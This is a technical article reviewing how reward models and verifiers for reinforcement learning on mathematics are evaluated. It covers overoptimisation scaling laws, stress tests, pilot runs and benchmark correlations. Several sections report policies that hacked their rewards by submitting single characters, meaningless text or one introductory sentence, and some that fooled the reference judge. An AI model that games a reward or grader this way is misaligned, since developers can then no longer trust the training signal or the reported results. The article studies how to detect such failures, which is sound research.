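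The developer doesn't need new samples for each N. Suppose the pool for a problem has *M* solutions, ranked from the lowest score (*k* = 1) to the highest (*k* = *M*), and *c*ₖ is 1 if solution *k* is correct and 0 otherwise. The average accuracy over every possible choice of N solutions from the pool is

$$\sum_{k=N}^{M} c_k \, \frac{\binom{k-1}{N-1}}{\binom{M}{N}}$$

With a pool of four solutions and *N* = 2, the top solution is selected from three of the six possible pairs, the second from two and the third from one. When *N* is close to the pool size *M*, the estimate depends on only a few top solutions per problem, so the pool should be several times larger than the largest *N* of interest.

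### The shape of the curve

The standard measurements of this rise and fall come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used general instructions rather than reasoning tasks, and models from the GPT-3 series. Human labels would have cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then optimised policies against them.

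They measured how far each policy had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies assign to the same outputs. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score *R* followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α describes the initial gain and β the damage from over-optimisation, both fitted separately for each method. By these formulas, the gold score under best-of-N peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1 and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

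For best-of-N, the divergence depends only on N:

$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This gives a *d* of 1.8 for N = 64, 2.4 for N = 1,000 and 3.2 for N = 60,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then checked that it still held for N up to 60,000. A developer could fit α and β to a small rehearsal and extrapolate in the same way, but whether the formula holds for mathematical correctness is an open question.

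Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence.

They also explain why a fall is more worrying than a plateau. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher score still selects for higher quality. The expected quality rises by only a fraction of each extra point of score,

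$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

but it never falls. With equal variances, half of each extra point is real. A fall therefore needs something else, such as rare but very large errors, or solutions unlike those the reward model learned from. Gao, Schulman and Hilton think the unfamiliar solutions caused most of the fall in their experiments.

### How best-of-N differs from reinforcement learning

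*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) describes best-of-N as mimicking the first few iterations of reinforcement learning. Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged, so it can find only errors that the policy already makes. If a certain kind of wrong solution turns up once in 100,000 samples, a group of 64 will contain one about 0.06% of the time. Reinforcement learning needs to find it only once, because a high reward then makes it more common, and the policy may start making the same error on other problems.

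The rehearsal can also be too pessimistic, because it uses only the order of the scores. In the example above, suppose the correct solutions score 0.95, the overrated ones 0.99 and the other wrong ones 0.10. Best-of-256 picks an overrated solution 92% of the time. GRPO would give the correct solutions an average advantage of about +1.20 and the overrated ones +1.29, but the correct ones start out 40 times as common, so training would begin by making correct solutions much more likely. The overrated ones could still take over in a long training run, because once the low-scoring solutions have disappeared, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the remaining difference of 0.04.

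KL divergence is a poor way to match best-of-N sampling with reinforcement learning. In the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. The methods looked more alike when plotted against the score of the reward model being optimised, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score. The reward-model score at which best-of-N accuracy peaks is therefore a better guide than KL divergence to where a training run may start to go wrong, though still a rough one.

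### Stress tests

Testers use stress tests to look for errors that are too rare to appear in a sample. They alter solutions in ways that should have a known effect on the score, then check for that effect.

| Class | What changes | What a sound reward model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Empty or content-free responses | The response makes no mathematical claim | Give it a very low score |
| Padded or repeated steps | The solution gets longer but proves nothing more | Give no extra reward in total |
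| Rephrasing | The wording changes and the logic stays the same | Give almost the same score |
| A single corrupted step | A correct solution gains one mistake | Lower the score clearly |

A test for padding must use the total reward exactly as training will calculate it, because the needless steps that Gao, Xu and colleagues found scored low individually but still raised the sum. If the scores for a problem all lie between 0.90 and 0.95, even a shift of 0.05 from rephrasing is too much, because GRPO will train the model on that difference.

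Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, applied several such changes to the solutions in ProcessBench and measured the average change in score for two process reward models.

| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Wordier solution | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Unsupported assumption added to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
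| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Question from another problem | −0.32 | −0.20 |

The wording did not affect either model's scores, as it should not, but adding an unsupported assumption barely changed Skywork's. This may be partly because the models combine step scores differently. Qwen scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so one rejected step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. Skywork uses the score of the last step, which may no longer reflect an earlier mistake. Some of the added assumptions may also have been harmless. In the one example that Tiwari and colleagues print, the solution assumes that two numbers are greater than 20 and then continues as before.

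Averages can hide the failures that matter most. Qwen's average of −0.78 combines many solutions that lost nearly all of their score with a substantial group that lost almost none, and a policy needs only the second group to exploit the reward model. The result for swapped questions is unclear, because Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork detects a swapped question and Qwen largely doesn't, but the averages they report suggest the opposite.

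Reward models trained on general preferences seem less stable under rewording. *reWordBench* (2025) found that top models on RewardBench got much worse when their inputs were transformed, often falling below chance. Training a reward model to give similar scores to an input and its paraphrase made it more robust, even to kinds of change not seen in training.

### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

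*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the same verifiers in static tests, stress tests and training. Their task was easier than that of most reward models because they received the reference answer. A rule checked each answer first, and the verifier judged only those the rule rejected. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO on DeepscaleR, a set of mathematics problems.

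Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, as a verifier, using about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o. They compared the original and fine-tuned models with xVerify-3B-Ia. The first two write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, whereas xVerify-3B-Ia is discriminative, meaning that it gives a verdict without writing any reasoning.

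| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Content-free answers accepted | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generative model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6% | No reward hacking seen |
| Fine-tuned generative model | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5% | Hacked from about step 450 |
| Discriminative model | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | No reward hacking seen |

Precision and recall are averaged over four datasets and cover only answers that the rule had rejected. Fine-tuning improved both, so a developer using this test to choose between the two generative models would have picked the fine-tuned one, which failed during reinforcement learning. From about step 450, the rewards it gave rose sharply while GPT-4o rated the same policy worse. The policy had learned to submit either a single character or a long stretch of meaningless text. The policy's best checkpoint averaged 55.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared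 with 57.3% when trained with the original model and 55.0% with the rule alone.

With the discriminative verifier, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues suggest that misleading text has more opportunity to influence the verdict when a verifier writes out its reasoning, and that training on verdicts alone teaches a model to ignore irrelevant features. But the discriminative model was also twice as large, more accurate and trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing out the reasoning.

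The stress test would have revealed the fine-tuned model's weakness, but it would also have ruled out the original model, which accepted 23.6% of content-free answers but was not hacked. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the flaw. Two other classes of misleading answer fooled another fine-tuned generative verifier, general-verifier, in 22.1% and 28.5% of cases. On a second mathematics dataset, Skywork-OR1, the policy trained with general-verifier still reached 60.6%, against 58.7% with the rule alone and 55.5% with the hacked verifier. Failing a stress test therefore shows that a weakness exists, but not that a particular policy will find it.

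Training can expose reward model errors that a test misses, partly because it samples far more solutions. Each batch in these runs had 1,024 problems with eight solutions each, so at one batch per step, the policy had generated about 3.7 million solutions by step 450. A best-of-64 rehearsal on 500 problems covers 32,000 solutions, all from the untrained policy.

### Reward that disappeared on rephrasing

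Tiwari and colleagues also used process reward models as the only source of reward. They trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024. With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never got above about 4%.

They then had the trained policy solve problems from AIME 2025 and rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics.

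| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had raised the reward by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, or 43%, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to style. The other 57% depends on something other than wording, which could include elaborate but invalid mathematics. It doesn't measure better reasoning, since nearly all the answers were still wrong. Tiwari and colleagues don't report how rephrasing affects the reward for the untrained policy's solutions, so some of the loss might have occurred without training.

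In the static test, rephrasing had lowered Skywork's scores by an average of only 0.02. That test used the larger 7-billion-parameter version, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that a reward model can be insensitive to the wording of ordinary solutions and still be sensitive to the wording that optimisation selects. Stress tests could be improved by applying the same changes to the top-scoring solutions from a large best-of-N rehearsal, which would be closer to those the model will score during reinforcement learning.

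The Qwen reward model failed faster and in a simpler way. Within 100 training steps, its reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to write one introductory sentence and stop. The sentence contained no mistake, so the response's lowest step score was high. Before training the policy, Tiwari and colleagues had used the reward model's gradients to search for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search had raised Skywork's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, but it failed against Qwen. Qwen's resistance to that search did not protect it from a policy that wrote almost nothing. The test for content-free responses is designed to catch this failure.

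### When the policy gets better

A reward model can also become less reliable without any reward hacking, because a better policy makes fewer obvious mistakes. *Variation in Verification* measured this effect using 15 models as both solvers and verifiers, without reference answers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Its false positive rate therefore rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Even if it accepted every correct solution from the stronger model, its Youden's index on that model's solutions could be no higher than 0.17.

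The comparison used only problems on which every solver made at least one mistake, so it doesn't simply reflect stronger models failing on harder problems. Weaker models often contradicted themselves. Stronger ones tended to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. A larger verifier didn't reliably solve this. When the solver was strong, filtering its solutions with GPT-4o helped little more than filtering them with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

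This study compared different models rather than one policy at different stages of training. A single run may improve a policy by less than the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. But the models in the study had not learned to satisfy the verifier, whereas a policy in training is rewarded for the mistakes its reward model misses. Testing on solutions from a model somewhat stronger than the policy shows how well the reward model detects subtler errors, but not how well it detects errors that training has selected for.

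Setlur and colleagues compared a policy before and after training in an artificial task. The policy, based on the small language model GPT-2 XL, received five numbers and had to produce a hidden sequence somewhere in its output. Doubling each number and adding 5 gave this sequence, so the input 1, 2, 5, 3, 8 required 7, 9, 15, 11, 21. They trained a verifier on the initial policy's outputs, used it as the reward, and measured its accuracy on the outputs of both the initial and the trained policy.

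The verifier was less accurate on the trained policy's outputs, even though training penalised drift. The problem was worst when the initial policy's outputs were very similar. Those outputs were easy to judge, but the verifier had learned little about any others. A high score on a policy with uniform outputs may therefore be less informative about later training than a somewhat lower score on varied ones. The task is far simpler than mathematics, so the direction of the result is more useful than its size.

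### A short pilot run

A pilot run trains the real policy for a limited number of steps using only the reward model's score, on problems that the developer can also check independently. At regular checkpoints, the developer samples new solutions and compares their average reward with their accuracy on the independent check. If the reward keeps rising while accuracy stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting an error in the reward model, and its highest-scoring solutions should show which one.

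Huang and colleagues monitored their full runs this way, sampling responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint and having GPT-4o compare the answers with the references. If the reward and the check disagree on 2% of 1,000 responses, the standard error of the gap between their averages is about 0.004, so sampling noise alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of 0.02. The developer should also count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected solutions separately, because equal numbers of each leave no gap between the averages.

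The main limitation is that exploitation can start late.

| Source of reward | Reward and true performance separate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen process reward model, mathematics | Within 100 steps | Tiwari and colleagues |
| Fine-tuned generative verifier, general science | About step 200 | Huang and colleagues |
| Rule-based checker, logic problems | About step 250 | Gupta and Joshi |
| Fine-tuned generative verifier, Skywork-OR1 | About step 400 | Huang and colleagues |
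| Fine-tuned generative verifier, DeepscaleR | About step 450 | Huang and colleagues |

A 100-step pilot would have missed most of these cases, but these numbers don't establish a safe length for a pilot because a step involves different amounts of training in different studies. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases. Policies began to exploit six of them after between 68 and 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A long pilot saves much less computing time, since each of Huang and colleagues' runs took about three days on 32 graphics processors.

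Running a pilot without the penalty for drifting from the starting model may make errors appear sooner. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, so a pilot without it should move further from the starting model in the same number of steps. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

A pilot run can also miss errors by chance. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, five of ten otherwise identical runs against a language-model judge collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. A single pilot would have had an even chance of avoiding collapse, and three pilots would all have avoided it about one time in eight. A policy that can tamper with the verifier may try to cheat, fail, go back to honest solutions, and succeed later, so a pilot that ended during the honest phase would give false reassurance. A pilot with a smaller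 policy may also miss errors that a stronger policy would exploit, as Huang and colleagues suspected of their own runs.

The trusted check can also fail. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed closely with people's on 1,000 ordinary examples, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.93, but that doesn't show how it would judge outputs that training had shaped to mislead a verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained against reasoning judges also learned to fool the stronger judge used as the standard. A rule that compares final answers is harder to fool this way, but it accepts flawed positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. If the policy will later write proofs, a pilot on problems with numerical answers might not reveal that it skips the hardest step, because its final answers could still be right.

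## Do scores measured beforehand predict the result of training?

To test whether scores measured beforehand predict the result of training, researchers train several policies in the same way, each against a different reward model, and then correlate the reward models' earlier scores with the policies' performance. For *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of general reward models, each training run took two days on 16 graphics processors. Because training takes so much computation, most studies use only five to 17 reward models, few enough for a high correlation to arise by chance.

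The main comparisons include *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) and *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). In the table, a Pearson correlation measures how closely the results follow a straight line, while a Spearman correlation compares only the order of the reward models.

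| Study | Reward models | Tasks | Measure of success | Correlation with the earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen, Lou and colleagues | 10 | Chat, safety, code, mathematics | Score from another of the 10 | Spearman 0.75 for best-of-N, 0.61 for PPO |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Mostly chat | Votes by people | Pearson 0.77 |
| *RewardBench 2*, best-of-N | 113 | Seven general benchmarks | Benchmark scores | Pearson 0.87 |
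| *RewardBench 2*, PPO | 17 | Nine general benchmarks | Benchmark scores | Pearson 0.72, Spearman −0.04 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13, with four policies | General instructions | Score from a separate reward model | Spearman below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Wang, Guo and colleagues | 5, with two policies | Mathematics and science | Benchmark scores, mostly on final answers | Pearson 0.97 and 0.96 |

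The PPO correlations for *RewardBench 2* are calculated from its published scores. Those for *PRIME* are the square roots of the published *R*² values.

### The studies from 2024

Wen, Lou and colleagues made 10 reward models of varying quality from one language model by flipping a different share of the labels in the training data. They treated each reward model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved when they optimised it against the substitute:

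$$\frac{R(\text{trained on substitute}) - R(\text{untrained})}{R(\text{trained on truth}) - R(\text{untrained})}$$

Here *R* is the policy's average score from the reward model that stands for the truth. Suppose the untrained policy scores 1, and its score rises to 3 after training on the truth but only to 2 after training on the substitute. The substitute then achieved half of the improvement that training on the truth did.

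Ranking accuracy predicted this measure better for best-of-N than for PPO. The difference was largest in mathematics, where the correlation was 0.61 for best-of-N and 0.15 for PPO. Wen, Lou and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence each other during PPO because one policy learns from all of them. The ground truth in these mathematics results was a reward model's score, not a checked answer.

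They also tested the noise model that Gao, Schulman and Hilton describe, in which only a fixed fraction of each extra point of score is real. If that model held, accuracy alone would determine the fraction, which would be half at 75% accuracy and about nine-tenths at 90%. The actual pairs didn't all fit this model. Among pairs with similar accuracies, some policies kept improving under stronger optimisation, while others got worse by the true score.

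Frick and colleagues measured success by people's votes. They built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations, then used nine reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of better and worse responses. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and its scores determined which responses counted as better. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

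The resulting policies had ratings between 1172 and 1216. Four of the nine were rated slightly below the original model's 1178, though within the margin of error. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these ratings. Mathematics was the most predictive of the five subjects with checkable answers.

The correlation of 0.77 is weaker evidence than its size suggests. With nine reward models, unrelated numbers produce a correlation above 0.67 about one time in 40, and Frick and colleagues compared dozens of combinations of measures and subjects. Their experiment also avoided the main difficulty of reinforcement learning, because it used DPO and the reward models scored only responses from the untrained policy. In that respect, it is closer to best-of-N than to PPO.

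### Why a good best-of-N result is not enough

*RewardBench 2* tests whether a reward model scores one correct response above three incorrect ones, in areas including mathematics, factual accuracy and safety. For the best-of-N comparison, each of 113 reward models chose among 16 responses from the policy Tulu 3 8B SFT. Scores on the benchmark's mathematics section predicted best-of-N results in mathematics and code particularly well. The team chose a fairly weak policy because stronger ones got too many of the 16 responses right for the choice to matter. The 0.87 may therefore be lower for a strong policy.

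The PPO runs with 17 reward models all started from the same policy. The table shows five of these models. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they are not comparable.

| Reward model built from | Trained on | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu preferences | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B RL | Skywork and Tulu preferences | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
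| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork preferences | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu preferences | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu preferences, deliberately flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1. Of the 17 reward models, the one in the top row scored highest on both the benchmark and best-of-16, but training with it raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points. The largest gain with any of the 17 was 6.6 points.

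*RewardBench 2* attributes this to mismatches between the reward model and the PPO setup. Reward models did worse in PPO if they came from a different model family than the policy, or if their training prompts differed from the PPO prompts. The Llama and Tulu models descend from the same Llama base model, so even a fairly small difference between model families mattered. Nine reward models had neither mismatch and no deliberately flipped labels. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7.

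This explains why the two PPO correlations in the first table are so different. The Pearson correlation falls from 0.72 to 0.21 without the reward model in the bottom row. The benchmark could identify a badly wrong reward model, but it was little help in choosing among decent ones. The two judges that Lai and colleagues compared fit this pattern, since they had similar accuracy but opposite results in training.

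The PPO scores also come from the best checkpoint across several settings, so they leave out any later decline. The nine matched reward models might therefore have differed more in a long run with no independent check for when to stop.

### How an accurate reward model can be slow to train a policy

A ranking says nothing about the distance between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this distance through the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own outputs for one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs:

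$$\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\right]$$

where *y* and *y*′ are two independent samples from the policy.

Suppose half of a policy's solutions to each problem are correct and the other half are fluent mistakes. Reward model A gives correct solutions 1.00, fluent mistakes 0.98 and nonsense 0. It ranks every pair correctly, but its reward variance for this policy is only 0.0001. Reward model B's scores for correct solutions and fluent mistakes always differ by 0.8, but on a fifth of the problems it gives the mistakes the higher score. Its accuracy is 80% and its reward variance is 0.16.

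The next table shows the simplest kind of policy optimisation, with two possible solutions per problem and no division by the standard deviation. *T* is the time the policy takes with B to go from 50% to 90% correct on the problems that B ranks correctly.

| Training time | Correct with A | Correct with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| *T* | 52% | 74% |
| 20*T* | 80% | 80% |
| 40*T* | 90% | 80% |

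A short run favours the less accurate reward model, and a long run favours the accurate one.

Multiplying all of A's scores by 40 would speed up training, but it would also widen the gap between fluent mistakes and nonsense. Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale to prevent such rescaling from affecting the comparison. A's weakness is that nearly all of its range separates fluent mistakes from nonsense, which this policy never writes. For a weaker policy that writes nonsense half the time and otherwise splits evenly between the other two kinds of solution, A's reward variance would be about 0.245, and training with A would quickly stop the policy from writing nonsense.

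Razin and colleagues prove general versions of both points. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power of −⅓, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time 10 times as long. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow. They also prove that which of two reward models works better can depend on the policy. The theorems assume exact gradients, and the comparisons between reward models assume a policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible output.

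They tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on general instructions. They treated the scores from a reward model called ArmoRM as the true scores. They then trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own responses and responses from an existing dataset, and made a sixth by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
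|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in the true score had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. Its correlation with an average of the two measures was 0.94. In the first two passes, the policy improved faster with one of the imperfect reward models than with the true scores. With longer training, the true score levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could fall.

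The negative correlation with accuracy may not be typical, because it comes from only six reward models, one of which the team built to be accurate and slow. Among the other five, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rise together, so the experiment can't show which of them matters. In a separate comparison of public reward models, training with the highest-variance model produced the largest increase in the reward being optimised, but that model was inaccurate and the true score did not rise to match.

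With GRPO, training would no longer be slow, because dividing by the standard deviation would turn A's gap of 0.02 into advantages of about +1 and −1. But GRPO would enlarge random variation of the same size just as much.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the reward model with the higher test score does not always train the better policy. The study used probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to judge whether answers to science questions met each item on a list of criteria. On a fixed test, a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model scored higher than one on a 1.7-billion-parameter model (F1 of 0.864 against 0.835). But the larger model's probe gave nearly constant scores within each group of answers, and GRPO training with the smaller model's probe produced the better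 policy. GPT-4o supplied both the test labels and the final scores, so both results measure agreement with GPT-4o rather than verified correctness.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Ranking accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues classify errors by their effect on training, and conclude that some don't harm it and a few improve it.

In the simplest version of their theory, each possible output *y* has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and raising it makes the output more likely. During training, the logit changes at the rate

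$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)$$

where π(*y*) is the output's current probability, *r*(*y*) is its score and *r̄* is the policy's average score. A common output with a fairly good score can therefore grow faster than a rare one with the best score.

Suppose a policy writes a complete proof 1% of the time and a half-finished one 30% of the time, with the remaining 69% split evenly among 69 bad attempts. The complete proof scores 1, the half-finished one 0.8 and every bad attempt −1, so the average score is −0.44. The logit of the complete proof rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144, while that of the half-finished one rises at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372, about 26 times as fast, so the complete proof becomes less likely at first. If the reward model wrongly gave the half-finished proof −1, only the complete proof's logit would rise. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an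 arbitrarily large amount of training time.

| Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores above the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn the bad output |
| A bad output that is more common than the best one scores above average | Harmful: the policy may get stuck on it |
| An output other than the best gets a wrong score that is below average | Usually benign |
| An output that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Benign for a limited time |
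| A mediocre output that is more common than the best one gets a low score | Beneficial: the policy avoids getting stuck |

The time limit in the fourth row matters for reward hacking. The theorem guarantees that a rare error stays harmless only if its initial probability is exponentially smaller for longer training runs. It therefore doesn't rule out policies discovering rare, overrated outputs late in a run.

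A small experiment by Shang and colleagues illustrates the danger of rewarding mediocre outputs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier and each earned half the reward, the policy sometimes learned only the easier one. It could learn both instructions when it earned a reward only for following them together. In other cases, partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed. Developers face the same choice in mathematics when deciding whether to give partial credit for some correct steps.

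From this theory, Shang and colleagues derived harm-aware accuracy. For a set *S* of test problems, each with a better response *y*⁺ and worse responses *y*₁⁻ to *y*ₖ⁻, it is

$$\text{HAcc} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S} \mathbb{1}\left[\max_k r(y_k^-) < \max\{r(y^+),\ \bar{r}\}\right]$$

The brackets equal 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. Ordinary accuracy uses the same formula without *r̄*. Suppose the better response scores 0.3, the worse one scores 0.4 and the policy's outputs average 0.6. Ordinary accuracy counts an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training will discourage the worse response anyway. If the worse response scored 0.7, both measures would count an error.

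This is less suitable for mathematics than for general instructions. If the better response is a correct solution, a score of 0.3 means training will discourage the correct solution too. Under the theory, this isn't benign, because the best outputs are an exception, but the formula doesn't distinguish them from other outputs. A reward model could therefore wrongly reject many correct solutions and still have a high harm-aware accuracy.

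Shang and colleagues trained four small policies against 13 reward models, three times each, on general instructions, with ArmoRM as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement from training better than ordinary accuracy, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it usually lost less of the possible gain. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to write did not reliably help.

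Every version of accuracy had a correlation below 0.4, and some correlations were negative. With 13 reward models, chance alone produces a correlation beyond ±0.55 about one time in 20, so none of these results clearly differs from zero on its own. The trends were similar when a different reward model was used as the ground truth and when a GPT model was the judge.

### Is accuracy still necessary?

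A reward model may still need accuracy, even if accuracy isn't enough. *RewardBench 2* calls it a prerequisite, and Razin and colleagues note that more accurate reward models are usually less prone to reward hacking. Training with the flipped-label reward model supports this, since it lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0.

A reward model's accuracy before training does not always predict the result. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can rank almost every pair wrongly and still improve a policy quickly, as long as it scores one very good output far above everything else. This is an extreme case, but it shows that accuracy matters mainly on the outputs that are likely to gain probability during training. In practice, a reward model may still need some minimum accuracy. Among the nine matched reward models in *RewardBench 2*, very low accuracy ruined training, but above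 a modest level, higher accuracy on a general benchmark made no visible difference.

Another reply is that the tests used the wrong prompts or the wrong responses. The evidence about prompts is fairly consistent. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on the training prompts predicted the results much better than accuracy on *RewardBench 2*. Wen, Lou and colleagues found that the rank correlation with PPO results steadily weakened as they paraphrased more of the test prompts. But testing on the training prompts does not fully solve the problem, because the correlations below 0.4 came from tests on those prompts.

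Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to test reward models on the policy's own responses. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, reward models that were accurate on the dataset's responses but not on the policy's tended to cause reward hacking. Wen, Lou and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's responses. Doing so changed the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO, which is within the margin of error, and from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N. However, their reward models all came from the same language model as the policy and differed only in how many labels were flipped, so they had little of the mismatch that on-policy testing is meant to reveal.

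The quality of the test responses mattered more in that study. For PPO, the most predictive tests compared very good responses with middling ones, probably because PPO moves the policy towards very good responses. For best-of-N, comparing middling responses with poor ones predicted results better. Using five responses per prompt instead of two also raised the correlation slightly.

*PoEM* (2026) combines policies already trained against other reward models to predict the policy that a new reward model would produce. It uses no accuracy score. For an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, it combined policies trained against five smaller ones from the same family. The combination achieved the whole reward gain. On 325 of 347 prompts, it was also closer to the actual trained policy than the policy from a second training run with the same reward model was.

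The method depends on already having suitable policies. The five related reward models together explained 87% of the variation in the new one's scores for the same prompt, while nine unrelated ones explained only 55%. The method predicts what a policy will learn from the new reward model, so a developer would still have to check whether the predicted policy's answers are correct.

### Evidence from reasoning tasks

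Most of this evidence is about following general instructions, and much of it uses a reward model's scores as ground truth. If that reward model also overrates fluent mistakes, a policy that learns to make them will be counted as a success. *PRIME* is closer to what a developer faces when training a policy to reason, because it measures success mostly by known answers.

Wang, Guo and colleagues collected 2,530 solutions to university-level problems in mathematics and science. Eighteen experts labelled whether each answer was correct and whether the reasoning supported it. The team then trained two policies with PPO against each verifier, rewarding a solution only if its answer was correct and the verifier approved its reasoning. The last two columns of the table show averages over seven benchmarks.

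| Verifier | Answers judged correctly | Whole solutions judged correctly | Flawed positives caught | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | – | – | – | 17.1 | 24.8 |
| Math-Verify, a rule | 67.7% | 65.9% | – | 35.0 | 39.1 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.7% | 73.3% | 4.7% | 34.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.4% | 75.2% | 22.1% | 34.4 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.8% | 77.3% | 29.4% | 37.2 | 42.1 |
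| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.0% | 79.7% | 36.8% | 41.3 | 44.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.0% | 81.6% | 45.9% | 41.7 | 47.1 |

Across the five language-model verifiers, accuracy in judging whole solutions predicted the policies' results with an *R*² of 0.937 for the smaller policy and 0.920 for the larger one. Including the rule-based verifier, Math-Verify, lowers these figures to about 0.59 and 0.85, because it had the worst test score but trained the smaller policy better than two of the language models did. Even without Math-Verify, the estimates are imprecise because they rest on only five points. For the smaller policy, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation coefficient runs from about 0.6 to almost 1.

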